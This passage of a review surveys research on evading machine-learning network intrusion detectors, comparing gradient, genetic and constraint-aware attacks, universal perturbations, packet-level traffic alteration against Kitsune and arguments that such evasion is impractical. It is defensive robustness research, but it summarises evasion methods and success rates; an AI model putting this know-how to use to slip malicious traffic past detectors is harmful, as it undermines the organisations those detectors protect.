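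The inequality is correct, but an ordinary test does not compute the right side, because PGD tries a limited number of perturbations and may miss the worst one. PGD's success rate is therefore a lower bound on what an unconstrained attacker could achieve. Only a proof covering all of B would guarantee that no legal perturbation inside it works. Sheatsley and colleagues point to two methods that can give such proofs for l-infinity budgets, but considered both too limited for practical use at the time.

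The inequality also covers only legal records inside B. Changing a categorical feature moves a record an l-infinity distance of 1, so a test with a budget of 0.1 excludes every such change. The test can therefore overstate the danger for some flows and understate it for others.

In the linear model from the TCP example, the TCP indicator has a weight of 3 and a score above 0 means "malicious". Suppose FGSM attacks two malicious TCP flows and may change only the protocol indicators, with a budget of 0.1.

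- The first flow has a score of 0.2 and carries an attack that works only over TCP. FGSM lowers the score to −0.1, so the test counts the flow as an evasion. But the altered record is illegal, and the attacker has no legal alternative.
- The second flow has a score of 0.5 and carries an attack that also works over UDP. FGSM lowers the score only to 0.2, so the test counts the flow as safe. But switching to UDP lowers it to −2.5, and the attacker evades detection.

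The test reports that one flow in two can evade detection. This is the correct rate, but the test is wrong about both flows.

The same gap affects Merzouk's comparison of detectors trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct decisions. The study used FGSM and BIM with perturbations of up to 0.1. On UNSW-NB15, when the adversarial examples were generated on a separately trained model, detectors trained with A2C missed about 10% or fewer of the malicious records, while some of the other detectors missed more than 80%. A2C may well be the more robust choice, but no perturbation in the test could turn one category into another, so the test did not measure how either kind of detector would respond to a legal change of protocol or service.

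A tester can restore the upper bound by adding every legal category switch to B, along with the corrections each switch requires in other features. An l-infinity budget can still limit the continuous features. The test may be too pessimistic, because B would still contain illegal records, but it would no longer leave out these legal ones.

### Training on illegal examples

Illegal examples might also be useful in training. In adversarial training, the usual way to make a model more robust, the developer looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even after the worst allowed perturbation:

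$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. If S contains only legal perturbations, the attack that solves the inner problem must produce only legal perturbations, which usually makes it slower and harder to build. PGD is fast and is included in standard software, so developers would save a lot of work if training against it also protected the model from legal attacks.

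Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on text classification, botnet detection and malware detection, using seven datasets in all. For each task, they trained some models on examples from a realistic attack, which respects the rules of the domain, and others on the same number of examples from an unrealistic attack, which does not. They then measured how well the models withstood the realistic attack. For botnets, the realistic attack was FENCE, Chernikova and Oprea's framework, which updates families of dependent features together.

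In botnet detection, illegal examples could protect models as effectively as legal ones. In the other two tasks, they gave limited protection or none, and adding more of them did not help.

To explain the difference, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions in which the two kinds of attack moved each record. They also compared how far the attacks went, using a measure they call aggressiveness:

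$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here D is the straight-line distance, x is the original record, x̂ is the altered one, and xⁿⁿ is the nearest genuine record from the attacker's target class that the model classifies correctly. If a malicious flow is at a distance of 2 from the nearest such benign flow and the attack moves it by 0.5, the aggressiveness is 0.25. Dividing by the distance to a real record makes the measure comparable across datasets with different features.

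In the botnet and text tasks, the illegal examples moved in similar directions to the legal ones and about as far. In the malware task, they moved in different directions and over a much shorter distance, so a model trained on these illegal examples learned to resist changes that the realistic attack did not make. This explanation seems plausible, but it comes from only three tasks, and the text result shows that similar directions and distances do not guarantee full protection.

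The botnet result is the most relevant one for flow records. It suggests that an attack can be useful for training even if it is a poor measure of danger, because an impossible record can expose the same weakness as a possible one. However, the botnet test used only one legal attack. Merzouk lists as a drawback of adversarial training that it protects a model only against the attacks used in training. Protection against FENCE is an exception, but it may not extend to an attacker who switches categories instead of adding traffic.

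Training on illegal examples also saves only a modest amount of computing time for botnet detection. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds per example for PGD on the botnet data and 0.95 seconds for FENCE, so 10,000 examples take 20 minutes with PGD and about 2 hours 40 minutes with FENCE. For malware, the same number takes 20 seconds with PGD and more than five days with the realistic attack. A developer who already has the rules for network data therefore has little reason to train on illegal examples. Other developers would mainly save the work of writing those rules.

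## The view that legal attacks still succeed

An attack that ignores the rules can produce only illegal records even where legal adversarial examples are common. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) ran several attacks on a neural network that recognises botnet traffic in the CTU-13 dataset. PGD fooled the network on all 389 malicious test records but produced no legal record within the budget. Their own genetic search, which accounts for the rules, found a legal record that fooled the network for each of the 389 records. Someone who had run only PGD and discarded the illegal results would have concluded that the rules gave complete protection.

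The attacker needs only one legal record that the model mislabels. If 99% of the changes that would fool a model are illegal, an attacker who tries those changes at random needs about 100 attempts on average to find a legal one, and can check each against the rules without sending any traffic. Even a very high share of illegal changes may therefore only make the search longer.

### How the Adaptive JSMA chooses a change

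In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues tested their expectation that constraints make models less vulnerable. Their modified JSMA corrects conflicts with the protocol as it runs. They called it the Adaptive JSMA because it also chooses the direction of each change.

In the original JSMA, the researcher decides in advance whether the attack raises or lowers feature values. The Adaptive JSMA considers both. Feature i is a candidate if

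$$\left(\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i} > 0 \;\text{ and }\; \sum_{j \neq t}\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} < 0\right) \;\text{ or }\; \left(\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \;\text{ and }\; \sum_{j \neq t}\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} > 0\right)$$

Here f_t is the model's output for the target class, "benign", and the sums cover all the other classes. The left bracket describes features the attack should raise, and the right one describes features it should lower.

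Suppose that raising the packet count increases the benign output at a rate of 0.3 and reduces the other outputs at a combined rate of 0.2. The packet count then scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Raising the number of failed logins reduces the benign output at a rate of 0.5 and increases the other outputs at a combined rate of 0.4. An attack that can only raise values gives failed logins a score of zero and picks the packet count. The Adaptive JSMA gives failed logins a score of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so it lowers their number instead.

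Sheatsley and colleagues split the NSL-KDD training records into five parts and trained a small neural network on each. In one run they used half of the test set, or 11,272 records. The network already mistook 2,532 malicious records for benign ones, which left 3,884 malicious records to disguise. The attack succeeded on at least 99% of these in each of the four attack families, changing about four encoded inputs on average. Success rates exceeded 95% on both NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, about as high as on two image datasets. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that the constraints in the two network datasets offered no robustness.

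The network in this run missed 39% of the malicious records even before the attack. A more accurate detector might be harder to fool, but accuracy alone gives little protection. The CTU-13 network scores a malicious flow higher than a benign one 99% of the time, yet it failed on all 389 records when attacked.

### One perturbation for many records

A universal perturbation is a single set of changes that fools a model on many different inputs. An attacker can compute it in advance and apply it to new traffic at almost no cost. Sheatsley and colleagues call theirs "adversarial sketches" and build them as follows:

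1. They run the Adaptive JSMA on half of the test records.
2. They count how often it raises or lowers each feature, including the changes that resolve conflicts.
3. They take the n most frequently changed features, each with its usual direction.
4. They apply this list to every record in the other half of the test set.

Some sketches fooled the network they came from on every record. On NSL-KDD, sketches of six to nine features also succeeded more than 70% of the time against most of the other types of model. Sometimes three features were enough to fool a model on more than 80% of inputs.

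This fragility surprised Sheatsley and colleagues, who attribute it partly to the small number of features and partly to skewed distributions, such as the concentration of IRC in benign records. Images have many more features, and their values are spread more evenly across the classes. This explanation also limits how far the result applies to current systems, because NSL-KDD is old and today's traffic gives a detector no basis for associating IRC with harmless connections. But the high success rates on UNSW-NB15 suggest that newer data has its own weaknesses.

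It is less clear that the sketches themselves are legal. A sketch that sets the IRC indicator to 1 must also set the indicator for the record's old service to 0, but the old service differs between records and the sketch is a fixed list. Sheatsley and colleagues say that the sketches obey the domain's rules, but their published procedure does not repair a record after applying a sketch, so some of the successful records may have had two services.

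Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, blocked the IRC route by fixing the protocol, service and status. This left 29 encoded features of NSL-KDD. The attacks could increase but not decrease most of them, because a sender can add empty packets but may break the attack by removing data. Before any changes, 36.83% of the malicious records evaded detection, averaged over 11 models. Random changes raised this to 58.31%, a genetic algorithm to 65.92% and a generative network to 66.40%, so the two more elaborate methods beat random changes by only about eight percentage points.

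The averages combine very different results. The genetic algorithm got 99.95% of the records past a support vector machine. Against logistic regression, all the attacks did worse than sending the traffic unchanged. The genetic algorithm had searched for records that would fool a vote of four other models, and its changes evidently did not work against logistic regression.

### Repairing dependent features

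The protocol rules in the Adaptive JSMA cannot express equations between numbers. FENCE, the framework by Chernikova and Oprea, handles these equations by recalculating the whole family of dependent features after each change. For example, if it raises the total in the invented flow record from 1,000 to 1,100 bytes, it also sets the mean size of the 10 packets to 110 bytes.

Other kinds of rule have their own updates. For example, if one feature must lie between two multiples of another, the attack clips it to that range. The record is legal after every step, so it needs no final repair that could undo the attack's progress. FENCE then converts the result back into raw data, such as a list of connections to add. In the botnet test, 12 additional connections were enough to change a prediction from malicious to benign.

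The disadvantage is that someone has to define the families of features and write the update for each one. Simonetto and colleagues argue that moving such an attack to another domain would require drastic changes.

### Penalties for broken rules

Simonetto and colleagues wanted a method that needs only a list of rules. Their software turns each rule into a penalty that is 0 if the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

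| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | max(0, a − b) |
| a equals b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| a is one of several listed values | the distance from a to the nearest listed value |
| Rules A and B both hold | the sum of their penalties |
| Rule A or rule B holds | the smaller of their penalties |

For the rule that total bytes equal packets times mean size, the penalty is

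$$\text{penalty} = |t - p \times m|$$

The original invented record has a penalty of |1,000 − 10 × 100| = 0. The record from the unconstrained attack has a penalty of |1,060 − 10.4 × 93| = |1,060 − 967.2| = 92.8. Packet counts must also be whole numbers, so the distance from 10.4 to 10 adds 0.4, for a total of 93.2.

Constrained PGD subtracts these penalties from the loss that PGD tries to increase:

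$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L(x+\delta, y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x+\delta)$$

A change is now worthwhile only if it increases the loss by more than it increases the penalties. That comparison depends on the units. A penalty of 92.8 bytes would outweigh almost any loss, so the attack would do little except try to satisfy the equation. If the software first divided all byte counts by a range of 1,000,000, the penalty for the same violation would be only 0.0000928, which would have almost no effect on the attack.

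Gradients also work poorly for some penalties. Constrained PGD therefore includes only convex penalties in its objective, which have no misleading low points where a search can get stuck. A penalty based on the product of packets and mean size is not convex. The attack repairs such rules after each step, for example by recalculating the total, so it combines penalties with the repair method. Its successor, CAPGD, adjusts the step size during the attack and uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

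### Searching without gradients

The genetic search from the botnet test, MoEvA2 (later called MOEVA), uses the same penalties but needs only the model's probability score, so it can attack decision trees. It starts with many copies of the original record, which is legal by definition, then combines pairs of records and changes some of their features at random. It keeps the records that do best on three measures, where lower is better: the probability of the malicious class, the distance from the original and the total penalty. A record counts as a success only if the model mislabels it, it is within the budget and its penalty is exactly 0.

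| Dataset and model | Attack | Mislabelled, legal or not (%) | Mislabelled and legal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | PGD | 22.20 | 0 |
| Loans, neural network | Constrained PGD | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| Loans, neural network | MoEvA2 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| Botnet, neural network | PGD | 100 | 0 |
| Botnet, neural network | Constrained PGD | 17.57 | 0 |
| Botnet, neural network | MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 |
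| Loans, random forest | MoEvA2 | 61.84 | 41.51 |
| Botnet, random forest | MoEvA2 | 7.62 | 5.41 |

Constrained PGD also failed completely on the botnet data. A tester would have had good reason to trust this result, because the attack was built to respect the rules, but the network was fully vulnerable.

The random forest did far better on the same botnet data. Zaro's tree-based models also withstood nearly every attack, so trees may be a safer choice for this kind of traffic. MoEvA2 could have missed some legal examples, because a genetic search isn't guaranteed to find them.

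Simonetto and colleagues also found two ways to make models more robust. Retraining on legal adversarial examples reduced MoEvA2's success rate to 0.80% on the cybersecurity data, but only to 85.20% on the loan data. They also added constraints by creating extra features with non-convex relationships, and found this as effective as retraining. Constraints can evidently protect a model if the defender designs them to be hard to satisfy.

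MOEVA is slow, so the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) tries faster methods first. The version in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) runs constrained PGD, then CAPGD on the records where that failed, then MOEVA on the remaining records. This order reduced computation by up to a factor of five. In one case, though, MOEVA still found most of the legal adversarial examples, succeeding on 65.5% of all records after constrained PGD had succeeded on 17.3% and CAPGD on another 15.1%.

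### Projection with a solver

An attack can also ignore the more complicated rules at first and correct the record at the end. CaFA, by Ben-Tov and colleagues, first runs TabPGD, which already respects value types. A solver then changes the record until it satisfies every rule. The rules come from software that mines databases for combinations of values that never occur, such as UDP with a SYN flag.

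A legal record can lose the attack's effect, as rounding did in the TCP example. In the linear model from the section on dependencies, raising the mean packet size from 100 to 110 bytes lowered the invented flow's score from 0.1 to −0.1, enough to pass as benign, but broke the equation. A solver could repair the record in at least three ways:

- raise the total to 1,100 bytes, which gives a score of 0.2;
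- return the mean to 100 bytes, which restores the original 0.1;
- reduce the count to 9 packets and the total to 990 bytes, which gives −0.13 if the packet count has no weight of its own.

All three records are legal, but only the last one fools the model, and a solver that checks only the rules could return any of them. Simonetto and colleagues had this problem when they combined ordinary PGD with a solver. On the botnet data, the solver made every record legal, but none of them still fooled the network. On the loan data, it found a legal record within the budget only 2.43% of the time.

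Ben-Tov and colleagues report that, on three datasets, CaFA produced legal adversarial examples more often than earlier attacks, with fewer and smaller changes. One likely reason is that TabPGD leaves the solver less to correct. The rules they mined were also better than those in earlier work at accepting genuine records and rejecting impossible ones.

Yadav and colleagues used CaFA to compare model types and concluded that kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to training records, resist attacks better than ordinary neural networks. Most of their evidence comes from images, though.

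### Penalties that grow during the attack

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, address the problem of choosing how much a violation should cost. Their method lets the cost rise until the attack obeys the rule. For one record and one rule, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda h + \frac{\rho}{2}h^2 + \mu v + \frac{\varrho}{2}v^2$$

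Here h is the amount by which the record breaks the rule, and v is the amount by which the model's score still falls short of producing the wrong label. The method thus treats fooling the model as one more rule. The numbers λ and μ, called Lagrange multipliers, are the current weights on the two violations. The squared terms make the penalty for large violations especially high.

After each change to δ, the attack adds ρ times the violation to λ. Suppose λ starts at 0, ρ is 1 and the record breaks the rule by 0.5. Then λ rises to 0.5. If the next record still breaks the rule by 0.4, λ rises to 0.9, even though the violation is smaller. If a rule stays broken, the attack also increases ρ from time to time, up to a limit. When a record satisfies the rule by a margin, λ can fall again.

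Nishad and colleagues compared this method with PGD and MoEvA2 on five datasets. IDS contains network traffic from 2018, IoMT contains traffic from medical devices, and LCLD contains loan applications. SWaT and WADI contain sensor readings from two water plants. The table gives the percentage of records for which each attack found a legal adversarial example. The long search used about twice as many rounds, and MoEvA2 also had ten times as many candidates per round.

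| Dataset | PGD | MoEvA2, short search | MoEvA2, long search | New method, short search | New method, long search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 2.2 | 63.4 | 95.6 | 83.8 | 94.4 |
| IoMT | 12.6 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
| LCLD | 0.0 | 19.4 | 69.4 | 45.2 | 56.6 |
| SWaT | 32.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| WADI | 1.0 | 3.8 | 28.0 | 25.6 | 28.8 |

On IDS, both constraint-aware attacks eventually reached a success rate of about 95%, while PGD reached only 2.2%, which would make the model look safe. The new method is also much faster than MoEvA2, taking 7.6 milliseconds per round in the long IDS search compared with 554.2.

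CAPX, the universal version, looks for one perturbation that works on many records. It succeeded on 58.3% of unseen IDS records but only 2.9% of the loan applications. The low figure may be due to exact equations between features, such as the one that determines the monthly instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. The IDS data has a similar equation for packet sizes. Raising the mean packet size by 10 bytes requires 100 more bytes in total for a flow with 10 packets and 200 more for a flow with 20, so no single list of changes can satisfy the equation for both.

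In the network traffic experiments, the universal tests started from normal records, so a success means that the model mistook harmless traffic for an attack. Someone could use this to flood a security team with false alarms, but it does not hide malicious traffic. The tests on single records probably used normal records too. The assumed attacker can also change every feature directly, as long as the result obeys the rules, so these tests have no equivalent of the frozen features in Zaro's masks. For the water plants, a "legal" record only had to fit relationships that Nishad and colleagues had learned from the data.

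### Tabular foundation models

Constraint-aware attacks also work against newer types of model. Tabular foundation models train in advance on many artificial tables. They then classify new records using a set of labelled examples, called the context, without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tests CAA on two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and on seven other models. The tests used the LCLD loan data, a set of phishing and legitimate web addresses (URL), and records of intensive-care patients (WIDS).

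For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of records in the attacked class, such as phishing addresses, that each labelled correctly before and after the attack. STG is a neural network that learns to ignore less useful features.

| Model | LCLD before | LCLD after | URL before | URL after | WIDS before | WIDS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 25.2 | 70.7 | 30.8 |
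| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 96.7 | 20.2 | 75.5 | 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 97.4 | 16.3 | 80.4 | 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 95.9 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 56.9 | 77.6 | 63.6 |

The same constraints applied to every model in each dataset, yet on LCLD, STG lost 13 percentage points and TabPFNv2 lost 51. The constraints alone do not determine how robust a model is.

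The accuracy figures after the attack are probably still too high for some models. The table uses 100 rounds of MOEVA's search, and when Djilani and colleagues increased the search from 50 rounds to 200, the accuracy of both foundation models on URL fell by more than half. Giving the gradient attack, CAPGD, more steps makes less difference. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) reports that in tests of CAA on other models, STG's accuracy on URL stayed at 58.0% whether CAPGD took five steps or 100. None of the three datasets contains network traffic. The botnet data has 756 features, more than the 500 the foundation models accept.

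### Refinement with a diffusion model

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to help the attacker, whereas Merzouk used one to remove the attacker's changes from a record. The method, CARDIFF, alternates between a few PGD steps and a refinement stage. In that stage, the diffusion model moves the record towards realistic data, and a gradient step after each move reduces the violation of the rules. Dogoulis and colleagues tested CARDIFF on the loan data and measured the violation as the sum of the squared errors in six rules.

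| Attack | Accuracy under attack (%) | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6 | 29.9 |
| Constrained PGD | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8 | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8 | 1.8 |

CARDIFF fooled the model more often than PGD and left a much smaller violation, but it was still 1.8. If a single rule accounted for all of that, the record would miss the rule by about 1.4 units. In the invented flow record, the total would be 1,001.4 bytes instead of 1,000, and a strict checker would reject it. The accuracy figures seem to count every mislabelled record, legal or not, so they do not measure how often a legal attack succeeds.

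CAPGD left more than five times the constraint violation of plain PGD, even though it is supposed to repair its records. Dogoulis and colleagues may have run it without the repair step.

### Attackers who do not know the model

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters or can read its probability scores. An intruder can usually do neither, so high success rates could exaggerate the practical danger. The usual reply is that the attacker can build a substitute model and create adversarial examples that may also fool the real one.

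Sheatsley and colleagues tested this with networks trained on separate parts of the same data. Of the adversarial examples that fooled one network, an average of 73% also fooled another. For the sketches, the average was 97%. Some examples also fooled other types of model, such as decision trees. These rates include only examples that had already worked on the first network, and the networks shared a dataset, features and design, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

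Djilani and colleagues found that attacks transferred much better between some pairs of models than others. On the loan data, examples made for VIME, another neural network, lowered TabICL's accuracy to 8.8%, slightly below the 10.2% from attacking TabICL directly. On the URL data, a direct attack lowered XGBoost's accuracy to 16.3%, while examples made for the network TabTransformer lowered it to 46.6% and those made for STG only to 77.4%. An attacker who cannot test the substitute against the real detector cannot easily tell how well its examples will transfer.

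They also tested attackers who used the same foundation model as the target but had only a tenth of its labelled context. On the patient data, these attackers did almost as well as those with all of it. On the web addresses, having the exact context gave the attacker a clearer advantage.

With transfer, the attacker doesn't need to know the model's parameters, but still has to know which features the detector computes. Chernikova and Oprea assume this knowledge even for their more realistic attacker, who lacks exact details of the algorithm and the training data. Keeping the list of features secret would make all of these attacks harder, at least until someone works out the list.

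## The view that only real traffic counts

Most of the attacks described so far return a record, but an intruder sends packets, and the detector computes the record from them. On a third view, a legal record therefore counts as an attack only after someone has found packets that produce it, sent them over a network and checked that they still do harm.

Written rules cannot settle whether a record could come from real traffic. Suppose the invented flow record also lists its smallest packet (40 bytes), its largest (400 bytes) and the standard deviation of the packet sizes, which measures how widely they spread around the mean. An attack sets the standard deviation to 50. The record still has 10 packets, a mean of 100 bytes and a total of 1,000, so it passes every rule described so far. But the 400-byte packet is 300 bytes from the mean, and no ten packets with these values have a standard deviation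 below about 100. A tester could add a rule for this case, but with 80 features in a dataset, the rules could miss many other impossible combinations.

### From packets to records

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put this objection into mathematical form. They call the set of real objects, such as programs or images, the problem space, and the set of feature vectors the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features x:

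$$\varphi(z) = x$$

For a flow record, z is a sequence of packets with their arrival times, and φ is the program that condenses them into a row.

An attack on records stops when it has found a perturbation δ that fools the model. To use it, the attacker has to find packets that φ maps to x + δ. For some records, like the one above, no such packets exist. Other records come from many different packet sequences. For example, ten packets of 100 bytes have the same count, mean and total as five packets of 60 bytes and five of 140. One sequence may carry a working exploit and the other random bytes, so the attacker cannot tell from the record whether the traffic is still an attack.

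Gradients are of little help in this search. With an image classifier, the attacker can compute gradients with respect to the pixels and edit the pixels directly. A traffic classifier may instead take flow records as input, and the program that builds them is not differentiable because it counts packets and splits connections at time limits. For example, if it closes a connection after 30 seconds of silence, a pause of 29.9 seconds leaves one record and a pause of 30.1 seconds produces two.

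Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that a real attack has to meet. They developed them mainly for software, but the same conditions fit network traffic.

- **Available transformations** are the changes the attacker can make to the object. For example, a sender can add or delay packets but cannot rewrite the server's replies.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the object still does what it did before. No program can decide this in every case, so Pierazzi and colleagues define it by a set of tests. For a port scan, a test could compare the open ports found before and after the change.
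- **Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. For traffic, this probably matters most after an alert, when an analyst opens the capture.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives any processing that does not involve machine learning. If a firewall drops malformed packets, an attack that depends on them fails.

Rules for records cover only part of this list. For example, they cannot require a scan to find the same open ports as before.

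### The side effects of extra packets

A change to the traffic usually alters more features than the attacker intended. If T is the change to the traffic, the new record is

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

Here δ is the intended change, and η contains what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, which change only because the altered object must stay valid.

Suppose the invented connection lasted two seconds, and the attacker wants to lower its mean packet size from 100 to 80 bytes without removing any data. The attacker can do this by adding five 40-byte packets, since 1,200 bytes in 15 packets give a mean of 80. The other features then depend on when the attacker sends the extra packets.

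| Feature | Original | Extra packets within the two seconds | Extra packets afterwards, at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean packet size (bytes) | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Packets | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Total bytes | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Duration (s) | 2 | 2 | 3.11 |
| Packets per second | 5 | 7.5 | 4.82 |
| Bytes per second | 500 | 600 | 386 |
| Mean gap between packets (ms) | 222 | 143 | 222 |

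The server may also acknowledge the extra packets, which changes the features of its replies. A tester can calculate the table entries from formulas, but the server's reaction depends on its software and the state of the network.

These side effects can make an attack fail. In the linear model from the section on dependencies, the original flow scored 0.1, and a legal record with a mean of 80 bytes and a total of 800 scored −0.1, which passed as benign. The traffic with five extra packets has the same mean but a total of 1,200, and it scores 1.1. Adding packets never lowers the score in this model, whatever their number or size, so an attacker who can only add packets cannot produce the legal record. An attacker who can send the same 1,000 bytes in 8 packets instead of 10 gets a score of −0.4. Whether the model is vulnerable therefore depends on how the attacker can change the traffic.

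Side effects can also help the attacker. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, when a feature-space attack pushes the model's score as far as the rules allow, converting it into a real object can only reduce the attack's confidence or leave it unchanged. An attack that barely crosses the decision boundary may end up on either side after conversion. JSMA stops as soon as the label changes, so its records have little margin for side effects.

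Even so, real attacks are not necessarily rare. Pierazzi and colleagues used a dataset of 170,000 Android apps to show that they could alter malware to evade a leading detector and a hardened version of it, in a few minutes per app on average.

### Experiments with altered packets

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, worked with packet captures of six attacks. Their software changed the timing of the malicious packets and added new packets, but never deleted or reordered the originals. In the main tests, it could increase the number of packets by up to 50% and make the traffic last up to five times as long. The attacker did not see the classifier or its output.

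The main target was Kitsune, a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags packets that depart from it. The table gives the percentage of previously detected malicious traffic that Kitsune no longer flagged. The attacker knew which features Kitsune computes in one test and had to guess them in the other.

| Traffic | Features known (%) | Features unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 99.42 | 83.46 |
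| Fuzzing (malformed inputs that probe for faults) | 98.69 | 82.68 |
| Port scan | 97.66 | 35.56 |
| SSDP flood | 78.53 | 53.19 |
| Password guessing | 71.81 | 49.50 |
| Distributed denial of service | 55.94 | 33.06 |

Real packets can evade a detector even when the attacker knows very little about it. The distributed flood did worst because its features were much further from those of normal traffic, and the budget was too small to make up the difference.

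These evasion rates are percentages of packets, though, and an analyst may need only one alert. Kitsune originally detected about 92% of the 8,079 malicious botnet packets, so an evasion rate of 99.42% still leaves roughly 40 flagged packets. In the distributed flood, more than 4,000 packets are still flagged.

Han and colleagues also tested six classifiers on features computed for whole flows, which are closer to the records in NSL-KDD. Depending on the classifier, 31% to 85% of the botnet traffic and 26% to 50% of the distributed flood traffic evaded detection. These rates are below the 100% that Simonetto and colleagues' genetic search reached on botnet records. The packets may not be the only reason for the difference, because the genetic search also had access to the model's probability scores and used different data.

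To check that the altered traffic still did harm, Han and colleagues replayed it in a test network for each attack. They compared the attack's result, amount of malicious activity and duration. The result, such as the eight vulnerable devices the botnet found, stayed the same for all six attacks. The two denial-of-service attacks lost bandwidth because of the longer gaps between packets, which Han and colleagues accepted if the loss was within the time budget. That budget allowed a fivefold slowdown, and a flood at a fifth of its original rate might not overload a larger server. The replay also did not measure detection, and the evasion rates come from the altered captures, so no single run showed an attack both succeeding and evading detection.

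The same study found that removing the 20% of features the attack could manipulate most easily lowered the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases, while the F1 score on ordinary traffic changed by no more than 5%.

More recent packet-level results are worse for defenders. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a success rate of over 96.65% in 80 attack scenarios against six detectors. Some of the detectors had resisted earlier attacks in tests or been mathematically proven to resist them. The attacker knows nothing about the model or its features and learns only whether traffic gets through.

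Jin and Apostolaki's PANTS (2024) generates adversarial traffic so that network operators can test and strengthen their own classifiers. Princeton University's *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* describes tests on three applications, with the attacker either at one end of the connection or along its route. PANTS succeeded more often than two earlier methods in every case. The conference paper of the same name reports that PANTS improved the classifiers' robustness by 52.7%. Operators who can generate realistic traffic may therefore not need to train on illegal examples, which protected models in only some of the tasks that Dyrmishi and colleagues tried.

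### What an intruder would need to know

Most intruders may still be unable to produce traffic that works in a laboratory. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker by five kinds of power: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the model, feedback from its output, and the ability to change either the traffic or the features.

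In practice, an outsider has little of this power. The detector is one of the best-protected parts of a network, and an intruder who controls it can bypass the defences without adversarial examples. If the detector comes from an outside vendor, even the organisation that uses it may not know the model's parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that few studies assume realistic conditions. They worry that the number of published attacks could wrongly persuade defenders that such detectors are unreliable.

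elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reach a similar conclusion after reviewing papers published since 2022. They find only three approaches that might work for an outsider, and each has a drawback.

- The attacker can change traffic blindly, but this may make it easier to detect.
- The attacker can infer the detector's behaviour from indirect signs such as response times, but these also vary with the load on the network.
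- The attacker can train a substitute model, but the study they examined gave the attacker half of the target's training data.

Han and colleagues' results support the objection to blind changes. Randomly spreading out the packets hid 63.28% of the botnet traffic from Kitsune's model but only 0.16% from another anomaly detector that used the same features.

Two of elShehaby and Matrawy's other objections are weaker. The first, repeated from an earlier survey, is that packet-level studies do not check whether altered traffic remains malicious, but Han and colleagues did check. The second is that an outsider gets no feedback from a detector. This is true if the system only alerts its operators, but a system that blocks traffic can reveal its decision to the sender, and Liu and colleagues' attacker relies on that signal.

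### The effect of retraining

An attacker who somehow learns the model's parameters also has to act before retraining changes them. Operators may retrain a detector regularly because normal traffic and attacks both change over time. elShehaby and Matrawy used a 2018 dataset divided by day to test whether retraining also weakens adversarial attacks.

They trained a neural network, a convolutional network and a support vector machine, then retrained each one daily on a random sample of all the data so far. The sample contained no adversarial examples. They attacked each model with FGSM, PGD and BIM, using gradients that were current, one day old or two days old. The table gives the recall (presumably the percentage of malicious records that the model detected) under PGD.

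| Model | Before the attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100 | 50.1 | 89.6 | 86.1 |
| Support vector machine | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Convolutional network | 100 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 98.2 |

One round of retraining removed most of the attack's effect on the first two models. PGD hid few malicious records from the convolutional network even before retraining. It mainly caused false alarms, which became much rarer after retraining.

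The support vector machine did surprisingly well. On both later days, its scores under all three attacks matched its scores before the attack to three decimal places. The model is linear, and part of its new training data came from earlier days, so its weights should have stayed fairly similar and the old perturbations should have kept some effect. A change in how the experiment scaled the data could explain the result, which needs to be repeated.

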